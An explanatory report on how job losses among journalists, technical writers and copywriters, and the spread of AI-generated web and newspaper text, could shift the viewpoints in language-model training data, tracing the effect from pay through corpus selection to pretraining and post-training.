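# How the decline of paid writing could shift the viewpoints in AI training data

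## How do people who write for the public influence an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model learns to predict from a huge quantity of existing text, much of it written for the public by reporters, Wikipedia editors, writers of software manuals, bloggers and press officers. Hardly any of them wrote with a machine in mind, but the model still learns from their facts, their phrasing and their judgments about what is worth mentioning.

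Some people who write for the public are paid writers, employed or commissioned to do so, such as journalists, editors, technical writers, copywriters and freelance authors. Others are creators, such as newsletter writers, bloggers and news influencers, who publish under their own names on platforms, whether or not they earn money from it. Both groups produce public text, which is text that anyone, including an automated program, could in principle read online or in print. If employers pay fewer people to write, and creators, press offices and language models fill the gap, public text may cover different subjects and favor different viewpoints in the next decade than it did in the last. Later models would learn from that text, but it is harder to say whether their values would shift as a result, because several things have to happen in between.

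### From public text to a base model

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European Union law requires, reports that the model's corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The text came from the public web, partner organisations, people using OpenAI's products, professionals who worked with the company to create examples, and earlier AI models. OpenAI's crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves copies) gathered pages between about March 2013 and May 2026. Because a corpus accumulates text over years, it can include both a newspaper story from 2014 and a newsletter from last spring. If the newspaper closes, its old stories can stay in the corpus, but they become a smaller and older part of it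 as new text is added.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the public web the largest source of text for training language models. Many developers get their web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive that a nonprofit of the same name has been building since 2008. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, and its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) notes that the nonprofit itself rejects descriptions of the archive as a copy of the internet, because it is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. Developers filter the archive before training because its pages include hate speech, error messages and many duplicates.

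Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that penalty. For example, if the passage is "The council voted five to two to" and the next word is "approve", a probability of 0.2 for "approve" gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Over trillions of tokens, the model becomes very good at continuing the sort of text that the corpus contains. No one marks passages as fair or unfair during this procedure, so a passage influences the model simply by being in the corpus.

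Developers decide how much of each kind of text to include in the training data. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of models that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released along with their training data and code. The team chose its mix of web pages, code, mathematics and other material by predicting how the resulting model would score on benchmark tests. That criterion isn't directly about whose viewpoint the text carries, so the share of writing by reporters or bloggers in such a corpus is largely a side effect of trying to raise benchmark scores.

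The model as it stands after pretraining is the base model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares it to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete. It has no settled opinion on anything, since it can continue a union leaflet as readily as a company's annual report. To continue either one well, though, it has to represent something about the person writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats human text as a mixture over the unstated beliefs, goals and emotions of the people who produced it, and a pretrained model as an approximation of that mixture. In symbols, with z standing for a kind of writer in a particular frame of mind:

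P(continuation | text so far) = Σ P(z | text so far) × P(continuation | z, text so far)

The sum runs over all kinds of writer. The first factor is how likely it is, given the text so far, that the writer is of kind z, and the second is how likely such a writer is to continue the text in a particular way. Changing who writes the corpus changes the first factor. This change matters most when the prompt gives few clues about the writer, because the model then relies mostly on how common each kind of writer was in the corpus.

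### What post-training adds

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer gives the model conversations between a user and an assistant and adjusts it so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants. In its summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) describes the aim of this stage as an effective assistant whose behaviour matches the values in "Claude's constitution", the company's statement of how its models should behave. Other developers spend the stage mostly on skills. For its largest model the K2 Team used it to improve web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and the following of instructions. (That team also runs a stage it calls mid-training, on more carefully chosen text. The prediction task is the same as before, so for present purposes it belongs with pretraining.)

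Paid writers can also influence a model by rating its answers. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes AI companies hiring journalists to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured, much as an editor would. A reporter who loses a newspaper job may therefore still influence models, but through these ratings instead of published stories.

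Researchers disagree about how much of the pretraining mix's influence survives post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a vast range of characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a worrying version of the same idea, in which the assistant's character may be a patchwork of fragments from many people's writing, including the values in those fragments. Who wrote the corpus would then matter even after a developer has worked hard on the assistant's behavior. It would matter much less if post-training can install values more or less from scratch. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

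### The five links

Put together, these stages give a chain that runs from the job market for writers to the values of a model.

1. **Pay.** Employers and clients pay fewer people to write for the public.
2. **Supply.** Other producers supply the new public text.
3. **Selection.** Crawling, permissions and filters decide which text enters the training corpus.
4. **Pretraining.** The base model learns from the resulting mix.
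5. **Post-training.** The developer's later training keeps or alters what the base model learned.

Job losses among writers change a model's training data in this way only if every link in the chain holds. OpenAI says its crawler is not designed to get around paywalls, so if a newspaper kept all its stories behind a paywall and never made a deal with an AI company, its closure would take away nothing that the crawler had been collecting. If the people who replace reporters write much as the reporters did, the average viewpoint in the corpus stays the same. The later links work the same way whether the jobs were lost because of AI, falling advertising income or something else.

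As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the whole process by which writers influence a model. Labour economists, media scholars and computer scientists have studied separate steps, mostly while asking other questions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) comes closer than most. It sorts the state-media pages in a training corpus into those from government-controlled outlets and those from independent ones, and tracks the two shares from crawl to crawl. This provides evidence about supply and selection for one kind of publisher. Further research is difficult partly because outsiders can rarely see who wrote the text in a commercial corpus. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its disclosure template says that developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped (smaller companies may list fewer). In the corresponding field for GPT-6 Astra,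 OpenAI names kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "community and general-interest sites".

### One council meeting, link by link

In a hypothetical example, a town council votes five to two to let a developer replace forty old rental flats with 120 new homes. Ten years ago, a reporter from the local paper would have sat through the meeting and reported the vote, the cost to the town, the objections of two tenants who spoke, and the mayor's answer to them. This year the paper has no such reporter, and the only two written accounts don't mention the tenants. In a press release, the council announces 120 new homes and quotes the mayor. In a newsletter, a resident attacks the decision because they expect traffic jams.

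The pay link broke when the paper cut the reporter's job. The press officer is still paid to write about the council, but the reporter, whom someone other than the council paid to do so, is gone. The press officer may also have drafted the release with a language model, which would make it AI-generated text, meaning text that a model wrote or substantially revised.

Either document could be dropped at the next stage, selection. Common Crawl chooses which pages to visit partly by how close a site is to the well-linked core of the web, and small local sites are far from it (Visokay and colleagues include a Zurich city council among their examples of sparsely linked domains). The newsletter's platform may also turn away AI companies' crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. The pages that are collected then go through filters. In *Whose Language Counts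 as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for its model GPT-3. It is a statistical classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and popular web articles, many of them from news sites, from random web pages. It scores each new page by its resemblance to the first group. A press release written like a news story might score well while a chatty newsletter full of "I" and "you" might not, in which case the corpus would keep only the council's version.

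A single meeting has almost no effect on pretraining, because a newsletter issue of 1,300 tokens makes up less than one part in seven billion of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Any noticeable effect has to come from thousands of towns losing the same kind of account at once. In an example with invented numbers, reporters mention residents' objections in 70% of their stories about council meetings, press officers in 10% of their releases, and newsletter writers in 40% of their issues. If the three groups write 60%, 30% and 10% of the text about council meetings, objections appear in 49% of it. If the shares become 10%, 60% and 30%, the figure drops to 25%, even though each group mentions objections as often as before. A base model given no hint of who is supposed to be writing would then leave objections out of its account of a meeting more often.

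Post-training could correct some of this. A developer can train the assistant to present both sides of a local dispute, and perhaps to point out that people living in the old flats may see things differently. But post-training cannot recover what the two tenants said, because nobody wrote it down. Web search would not help much either, since it would find the same press release and newsletter.

### Viewpoint, stance and opinion

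This report defines a text's viewpoint broadly, as what it favours, opposes, notices or leaves out, including which subjects it covers and whose account of them it gives. Left versus right is only one dimension. The part of a viewpoint that is easiest to measure is stance, which is support for, opposition to or neutrality on a stated issue. Suppose the issue is "the council should approve the new homes", and support scores +1, neutrality 0 and opposition −1. The reporter's story scores 0. The press release scores +1 and the newsletter −1, so their average is also 0. If they replace the story, the average stance stays the same even though the tenants are no longer mentioned. Researchers mostly measure stance or political slant, for good practical reasons, but a finding of "no shift" on either does not rule out this kind of loss.

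Arguments about bias also tend to run together the private opinions of a writer, the stance of the text and the stance of a model that learned from it. Surveys of journalists' party loyalties, for instance, concern only the writers' opinions. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, keep opinion and text apart. They take American journalists' party affiliations from voter registration records. They measure the slant of articles separately, with a language model that they trained to predict which party's politicians would share a given article on Twitter. In their theoretical model a journalist and a newspaper bargain over slant and wages, and the slant that gets into print is a weighted average:

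printed slant = (b × w + c × o) / (b + c)

Here w is the slant the journalist would choose, o is the slant the newspaper wants for that position, and b and c are how strongly each of them cares. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a journalist at −0.8 who works for a newspaper at 0 that cares three times as much will publish at −0.2. Extending the formula to a newsletter author, who has no newspaper to bargain with, makes c zero, so the same person publishes at −0.8. Subscribers can influence a writer much as an editor does, so the real difference may be smaller. Two people with identical opinions can therefore add quite different text to a corpus, depending on whom they work for.

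A model's stance shows only in its answers, which vary with the wording of the question and the developer's instructions. Anthropic tests its models on 150 political topics with 1,350 paired requests. The two requests in a pair are for the same kind of help, one for the left's side and one for the right's, and another Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth and quality. This test measures even treatment, not stance, so a model could do well on it and still leave the tenants out of both answers.

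## Are fewer people being paid to write, and is AI the cause?

American newspapers employed 338,200 people in 2008 and 82,200 in 2025. Official figures show less dramatic changes in other kinds of paid writing, and the US Census Bureau counts more journalists now than it did in 2018. AI probably explains some of the recent losses at newspapers, but it can't explain most of the decline since 2008, because most of those jobs had disappeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

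### Newspapers and reporters

Newspaper publishers employed 490,600 people in 1990, the peak in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* (2026), an annual series that counts all their employees, including those who sell advertising and run the presses. Report Earth's *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* (2026) uses the bureau's monthly figures, which show that jobs fell 8%, from 85,700 in December 2024 to 78,800 a year later. The December 2025 figure is preliminary, and it predates the Washington Post's layoffs of more than 300 journalists and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's announcement that it would close, both in early 2026.

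Most newspaper employees aren't reporters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* puts the occupation at 49,300 jobs in 2024, with 28% of them at newspaper publishers. That is about 13,800 reporters, or 15% of newspaper staff that year. A newspaper that closes its printing plant can therefore lose many jobs without publishing less text.

The number of reporters has fallen more slowly than the number of newspaper staff. BuzzStream's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells public relations software, tabulates government figures for reporters on an employer's payroll. Their number fell 23%, from 50,800 in 2010 to 39,250 in 2025, while total newspaper employment fell 69%. The government changed its method in 2021, so the 23% is approximate. Part of the difference is that most reporters work outside newspapers,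 mainly in television and online media.

The best available numbers for Britain come from announcements of job cuts. Tobitt (2026), in *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*, counts about 6,000 cuts across Britain and the United States combined in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. In 2026 the BBC told staff that it plans to cut about 2,000 jobs, roughly one in ten, though it is unclear how many are in news. The publisher Future proposed cutting 45 editorial jobs at technology titles such as Tom's Guide and Techradar while creating 15 new ones. Tallies like these count job losses but not new hires, so a reporter who loses one job and finds another a month later still adds one to the total.

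### Technical writers, editors and copywriters

Technical writers produce manuals, how-to guides and other documentation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers* estimates 46,400 jobs in 2025 and projects 46,700 in 2035, an increase of 1%. It warns that AI tools may slow growth by making each writer more productive. The starting figure is 10,000 jobs, or 18%, lower than in the bureau's previous projection, which O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists as 56,400 jobs in 2024 and 56,900 in 2034.

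Some of that drop may be re-estimation rather than lost work, since the bureau says its occupational survey isn't designed for comparing one year with the next. But technical writers' median pay also fell, from $91,670 in May 2024 to $90,390 in May 2025, while median pay rose for reporters, editors, and writers and authors. These figures suggest that demand for technical writers is weaker than the projected growth implies, but they don't show whether AI, layoffs at software companies or something else weakened it.

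Copywriters are harder to track because the government counts them together with novelists, bloggers, screenwriters and speechwriters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* lists 140,300 jobs for this group in 2025 and expects 139,900 in 2035. It predicts that AI will dampen demand but that online media and advertising will still need writers. About 65% of the group are self-employed, and a headcount is a poor measure of how much work they have. Suppose a shop used to commission 40 product descriptions a month from a freelancer and now commissions five, generating the rest with a language model. The freelancer has lost most of that income and the web has gained 35 AI-generated texts a month, but the freelancer is still counted as one writer. Online job platforms record the date and price of every commission, so their records can reveal a loss like this much sooner.

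WageDex's *Editor Job Outlook* (2026) collects the bureau's August 2026 projections for several of these occupations. The table lists them beside the 2025 counts. The two payroll figures come from BuzzStream's tabulation and leave out the self-employed.

| Occupation in the United States | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, correspondents and news analysts | 39,250 (payroll only) | −5.9% |
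| Editors | 105,000 | −1.1% |
| Writers and authors, including copywriters | 140,300 | −0.3% |
| Technical writers | 46,400 | +0.8% |
| Public relations specialists | 283,380 (payroll only) | +1.8% |

Reporters have the worst outlook, and it is worse than a year earlier, when the bureau expected a decline of 4% over ten years. Public relations, meanwhile, has grown steadily. Employers had 1.8 public relations specialists on the payroll for every reporter in 1999 and 7.2 in 2025. Those specialists are paid writers too, so the total number of paid writers could stay level while fewer of them report on institutions and more speak for them.

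### Journalists outside the newsroom

Census figures for journalism are much more encouraging. The Census Bureau asks households what work people do, so it counts freelancers and newsletter authors whom a survey of employers would miss. According to BuzzStream, the bureau counted 73,329 journalists in 2018, 87,515 in 2021 and 87,160 in 2024. A Washington Post analysis of census responses, described in MediaPost's *Putting The Finger On Jobs*, found almost 300,000 editors and reporters, slightly more than in 1990.

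If that is right, journalists have left newspapers without leaving journalism. Some certainly have, including Dave Jorgenson, known for the Washington Post's TikTok videos, who left after eight years at the paper and started his own company, Local News International. According to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), the Post's YouTube channel for his videos lost its audience almost overnight, and the new company overtook it. The institute surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers in 51 countries, and 39% worried about losing their best people to independent work like this.

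However, freelancing can't account for the whole difference between the two counts. The labor bureau's figure of 49,300 for 2024 also includes self-employed reporters, who it estimates make up only 16% of the total, or about 7,900 people. That leaves nearly 38,000 people whom the census counts as journalists and the labor statistics count under another occupation or not at all. Perhaps many of them call themselves journalists while their employers list them as writers or producers. The census is good evidence that the occupation has not collapsed, but weaker evidence that reporting has held up, because it records people's main line of work and not how much reporting they do.

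Journalism is also shifting from text to video. When the Reuters Institute's survey asked publishers how AI would change what they produce, they planned to put much more effort into video and audio and a bit less into text. Jorgenson still works as a journalist, but he mainly makes videos. A language model learns from a video only if someone transcribes it, so journalists could add less text to the web even if the number employed stays the same.

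### The McClatchy cuts of September 2026

On September 10, 2026, McClatchy, a chain of 30 American newspapers, laid off a large part of its reporting staff. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that at least 90 unionized journalists and media workers lost their jobs, not counting editors or any cuts at the 13 non-union papers. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine. Four papers in Washington State lost seven positions in total, including Tacoma's city hall and schools reporter. The Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter, and its Spanish-language sister paper, El Nuevo Herald, lost all its writers. *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the Bee laid off seven reporters and an editor, leaving roughly a dozen people to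 cover California's fifth-largest city.

Six months earlier, McClatchy had begun introducing a program called a "content scaling agent". So far it has used the program mainly to turn staff reporters' articles into new, summarized versions. Reporters at the Sacramento Bee learned of it only when an editor asked one of them to check an AI-written summary of that reporter's own story. In April, more than 30 of the Bee's staff refused to put their names on the program's output, and colleagues at other papers joined them. Many of the papers gave in and printed an editor's name instead, with a note about the use of AI. Several unions also filed formal complaints, because their contracts require the company to give notice, usually 30 days, before it introduces new technology.

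McClatchy's explanations for its layoffs concern money, though some of its reporters fear that the company replaced them with software. According to an internal memo cited in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026), revenue from consumers had fallen by 41% while spending on local news had stayed flat. When the Idaho union formally asked for information, though, the company replied that inability to pay wages was not the reason for the layoffs. Both statements can be true, since a company can afford its reporters and still decide that they bring in too little.

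The program also needs a reporter's article to summarize, so it cannot do the job of the city hall reporter in Tacoma. It might still have influenced the layoffs if managers expected it to fill the websites with several versions of each remaining story. In an earlier experiment, McClatchy's Miami Herald hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee machine-written material, but by July 2026 that person was just reporting on real estate, according to a colleague. The evidence so far suggests that McClatchy cut reporters to protect its profits while also investing in AI. It is unknown whether the company would have kept more reporters without the AI, but comparing its output before and after the layoffs would help settle that.

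### Advertising and mergers

The labor bureau attributes the decline in reporting jobs to falling advertising revenue at newspapers and broadcasters, and to mergers that let several outlets share staff and stories. Its explanation, in an August 2025 profile of the occupation, doesn't include AI.

The timing fits that explanation well. Newspapers lost 408,400 jobs between 1990 and 2025, 94% of them by 2022. Employment then kept shrinking at almost the same rate, by an average of 8.1% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 8.0% a year from 2008 to 2022. If ChatGPT and its successors had transformed the business, a break in the trend ought to be visible by now.

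One complication is that the losses had slowed just before ChatGPT appeared, to about 6% a year between 2020 and 2022. Had that slower pace continued, newspapers would have had about 87,800 jobs in 2025, which is 5,600 more than they did. Measured against the longer trend, the shortfall is only about 500. A rough estimate of the extra newspaper jobs lost since 2022, for whatever reason, is therefore somewhere between 500 and 5,600, out of a total loss of 23,800 in those three years. AI could be responsible for most of the extra losses or for none of them. (It could also have cost jobs that a recovery in some other part of the business replaced, which a calculation like this would miss.)

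Advertisers, meanwhile, kept spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that employment in internet publishing and search portals tripled from 67,000 in January 2007 to 206,000 in September 2016, although that category includes engineers at search companies as well as writers. More recently, advertisers have shifted money to individual creators. An industry estimate in the Reuters Institute's report puts American advertising with creators at $37 billion in 2025, with growth forecast at four times the rate of the media industry overall.

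Mergers are hard to separate from lost advertising because losing advertising often leads papers to merge. McClatchy's previous owners declared bankruptcy before the investment firm Chatham Asset Management bought the chain for $312 million in 2020. Once several papers have the same owner, they can all run one reporter's story, so readers in each town may still get a full page of news. The loss is greater in a training corpus, because developers try to remove duplicates, ideally leaving only one copy of the story. The labor bureau adds that a merger can also save jobs when the larger company has money that the smaller one lacked.

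Outside the rich democracies, some of the causes are political. Early in 2025 the US government froze more than $250 million in aid to independent news organizations in countries with little press freedom. Some of these organizations closed or laid off staff as a result.

### Lost search traffic

AI can also put writers out of work without replacing what they write. A search engine that answers a question on its own results page gives people less reason to visit the site where the answer came from. The site then shows fewer advertisements, sells fewer subscriptions, and may eventually employ fewer people.

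Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data that the analytics company Chartbeat supplied to the Reuters Institute. On American sites the drop was 38%. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell by 21%, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the report. The publishers in the survey expected to lose 43% of their search traffic over the next three years, and about a fifth of them expected to lose more than 75%.

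It is much less clear how much of this AI caused. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared on about 10% of American results when the institute wrote its report. If those results were typical of the ones that send people to news sites, the summaries would explain a loss of only about 10%, not 38%, even if nobody clicked through from them. Google had also largely kept the summaries away from hard news. Some people may have asked a chatbot instead of searching, and chatbots send publishers very few visitors. Google search sent them 500 times as many as ChatGPT did. But the comparison exaggerates the decline because it starts in November 2024, when the US presidential election would have brought American news sites unusually many visitors. Visits from social networks also fell, by 43% from Facebook and 46% from X over about two and a half years, mainly because those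 networks now show more video and fewer links.

AI is likely to affect practical writing most. Publishers of weather forecasts, television guides and lifestyle articles were the most likely to have lost visitors to AI Overviews. The survey's respondents plan to publish less of this material, including travel guides and product reviews, and to spend more on investigations and reporting from the scene. If they do, the first professional writing to disappear because of AI will be advice on what to buy and where to stay. Losing that is less worrying than losing court reporting, but it would still leave those subjects to companies with something to sell.

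### Direct replacement by AI

In the same survey, 67% of respondents said that AI had not led them to cut any jobs so far. Another 16% had cut a few staff or freelance jobs, and 9% had added roles. This is the best direct evidence on whether news organizations are replacing people with AI, and it suggests that few had done so on a significant scale by the end of 2025.

The result has several limitations. The institute chose respondents for their positions in the industry, so they are not a random sample of publishers, and managers have a reason to play down layoffs they blame on software. The question was also about jobs saved through efficiency, so a publisher that had lost a third of its visitors to AI answers and dismissed ten reporters could truthfully reply that AI had saved it no jobs. The survey also predates McClatchy's program, and AI has improved a great deal since the survey.

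AI can also replace writers without layoffs. Velora Cycling, a specialist news site, has one human employee, a former editor of Cycling News who checks and adds to what the AI drafts. According to the Reuters Institute's report, a site like this would once have needed a large team. Nobody lost a job there, so a survey of job cuts would miss the reporters the site never hired. It would also miss freelancers whose clients stop offering them work. The 67% figure is therefore weak evidence about copywriting, where much of the work is short commissions and a client can try a language model for the next one at almost no cost.

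### Why free copying could weaken the incentive to write

Some publishers fear that, in the longer term, AI companies will gradually destroy their own supply of text. The argument is that a publisher pays to report a story that others can copy for almost nothing. If AI products use the story to answer people's questions, someone else gets part of the benefit, and the publisher has less reason to pay for the next story.

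A simple model shows when this matters. A publisher that cares only about money will commission a story if

v × r + p ≥ c

where v is the number of visits, r the revenue from each visit, p any payment from AI companies, and c the cost of the story. Suppose the story costs $400, a visit is worth three cents, and AI companies pay nothing. With 20,000 visits the story earns $600 and the publisher goes ahead. If AI answers satisfy 40% of those readers, 12,000 visits remain, the story earns $360, and the publisher drops it. The readers who relied on the AI answer lose out as well, since there is no longer a story for it to draw on.

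A payment of $40 would rescue the story. Suppose five AI companies would each gain $20 from using it. Their combined gain of $100 would more than cover the $40, but no company would pay that much alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay and then copy the published story for free. A market can solve this if publishers can block crawlers and bargain as a group. They could then charge each company $8, and everyone would be better off than if the story did not exist.

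The basis for the payment matters as much as the amount. A language model can produce a page for a few cents, so a flat fee of $40 per page would mostly reward whoever generated the most pages. To support reporting, the fee would have to depend on something hard to fake, such as how often AI answers use a page for facts that appear nowhere else.

Real markets of this kind are at an early stage. Really Simple Licensing, which launched in September 2025, lets a website state its payment terms in a standard form. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, has proposed an alliance of publishers that would bargain together and might sell access, such as a live feed of news, instead of licensing articles. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of respondents expected substantial income from AI companies, 49% expected a minor contribution, and another 20%, many of them local publishers and public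 broadcasters, expected nothing. Governments could also cover the missing $40. Illinois gave newspapers more than $4 million in tax credits in 2025 for hiring or keeping over 250 journalists, or roughly $16,000 per journalist.

Pretraining on news takes few readers from newspapers, because a model that learned from last year's papers cannot report last night's council vote. The competition comes from AI products that look up new stories and summarize them. A model can compete with a recipe or a guide to fixing a tap by repeating what it learned in training, because the advice stays useful for years.

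The argument is also limited to writers whose income depends on attracting readers. A manufacturer pays a technical writer so that customers can use its product, and it benefits if a chatbot passes the instructions on correctly. A press office wants its message repeated as widely as possible, so it would welcome an AI company copying it for free. If free copying does reduce paid writing, it will hurt independent reporting much more than press releases, and the balance of viewpoints in public text could change even if the total amount of text did not.

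## Who produces the new public text?

By August 2026, about 24% of the web pages that Common Crawl collected contained text that a language model had written or revised. People and organizations, such as a roofing firm, a newspaper chain or a senator's office, decide to publish these pages and usually decide what they should say, rather than the model. Some of the pages replaced a paid writer's work, while others would not exist without AI. Evidence about them bears only on supply, the second link in the chain, because a page can be online without entering a training corpus.

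### AI-generated text on the web

The 24% figure comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) because AI-writing detectors are unreliable on short passages. They ran one detector on every page and a second on pages containing English, then corrected for the detectors' errors. Their model's estimate of the true share ranges from 22.9% to 24.4%.

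AI's share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both rates cover every page in a snapshot, including pages written long before ChatGPT, so AI's share of newly written pages must be higher than 24%.

AI-generated text is most common on obscure sites. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. On the highest-ranked sites, which include WordPress.org, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. The two lowest tiers, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida, hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 79% of the overall rise of 21.7 points since December 2021. Of that rise,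 15.7 points came from AI text becoming more common within those two tiers, and only 1.4 from the tiers' growing share of all pages.

AI-generated text appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English, a gap that was under one percentage point in early 2023. The non-English figure is less certain, because the detector caught only 36% of the AI-generated text in a test covering eight other languages. AI-generated text also appeared more often on longer pages, with a share of 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for those under 150. If that difference is real, AI accounts for a larger share of the web's words, which developers train on, than of its pages.

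A second research group got much lower numbers from the same archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, and on over a third of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. According to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the higher figure may not hold for undated pages. Both groups used the same detector. Pew counted the pages that scored above a cut-off, while Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages and also estimated how many AI-generated pages the detector had missed. It is unclear whether these choices explain a threefold difference.

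The two groups do agree on which kinds of site have the most AI-generated text:

| Web address ends in | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, all languages | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026, English |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

### Whose work these pages replace

This pattern suggests that AI is replacing writing by copywriters and amateurs much faster than writing by civil servants, academics or reporters at national newspapers. In the past, roofers and dog walkers usually wrote their own web pages or had a relative or a freelancer on a small commission write them. Employment statistics cover this kind of freelance work least well.

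But the number of AI-generated pages is a poor guide to the number of lost commissions. For example, three roofers might each have a new website. Anna used to pay a copywriter and now uses a chatbot. Ben still writes his own pages but asks a chatbot to tidy them up. Carla would have had no website without AI. All three sites count as AI-generated text in Visokay and colleagues' figures, although a writer lost work only on Anna's. The researchers did not follow individual pages over time, so their data cannot show how many site owners stopped paying a writer and used AI instead.

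The effect on the remaining human text is smaller than one would expect from the headline numbers. Even if 27.5% of pages in each of the two lowest tiers contained AI-generated text, those tiers would still supply about 67% of all pages without it, slightly below their 70.5% share of pages overall. Measured in pages, small businesses, clubs and individuals still write most of the human text on the web, but they now use language models for a large and growing part of what they publish.

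### Newspapers

AI use in newspapers follows a similar pattern. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labeled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. (If every newspaper counts equally, however many articles it publishes, the gap narrows to 8.5% against 5.0%.)

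A newspaper's use of AI seems to depend on its owner as much as on its size. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media both had rates above 15%, while Hearst's was below 1%. Advance Publications used AI in 81% of its weather articles. Across all papers, the rate was 28% for weather and 16% for science and technology, but about 5% for crime and 4% for war. Newspapers therefore used AI mostly for routine articles, and much less for stories that depend on a reporter talking to people.

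Newspapers differ from the web as a whole in how AI use varies by language. Only 8% of English-language newspaper articles showed AI use, compared with 31% of articles in other languages. About four-fifths of the non-English articles were in Spanish. Russell and colleagues suspect that local bilingual papers rely heavily on translation and other automation. They translated 300 English articles into 12 languages to check whether machine translation alone was setting off the detector, and found that translation was far more likely to hide AI use than to cause a false alarm. Spanish-speaking communities in the United States may therefore be losing human-written local news faster than their English-speaking neighbors. The layoff of every writer at El Nuevo Herald fits that pattern, though it happened a year after the audit.

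Readers usually have no way of knowing whether an article was written with AI. When Russell and colleagues examined by hand 200 articles that the detector had flagged, only seven authors disclosed that they had used AI. The researchers also found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of 100 articles labeled AI-generated, compared with five of 100 labeled human-written. If one of those articles enters a corpus, its errors enter too, under the name of a real newspaper.

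An earlier study, *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examined about 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. After ChatGPT appeared, the rate for opinion articles rose tenfold in local papers and almost ninefold in college papers. It rose least in major outlets. Hardly anyone was publishing AI-written articles before ChatGPT, so the starting rate was tiny and probably consisted mostly of false alarms. Even after a tenfold increase, the rate could still be small.

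Both newspaper studies are also somewhat out of date. McClatchy introduced its program for generating new versions of reporters' stories in 2026, after the audit ended, and today's models write far better than those of summer 2025, so the current rate is probably well above 9%.

### Guest writers on opinion pages

At the biggest newspapers, most of the AI-generated text comes from guest writers. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal during summer 2025. The regular columnists hardly used it. The heaviest users were politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests, some of whom used AI for every piece they published.

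The medical journal JAMA Network Open shows the same tendency. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7,251 articles published there from January 2022 to March 2025. They detected AI-generated text in 6.7% of invited commentaries but only 2.2% of original research articles. By March 2025, the rate across all article types had reached 11.3%.

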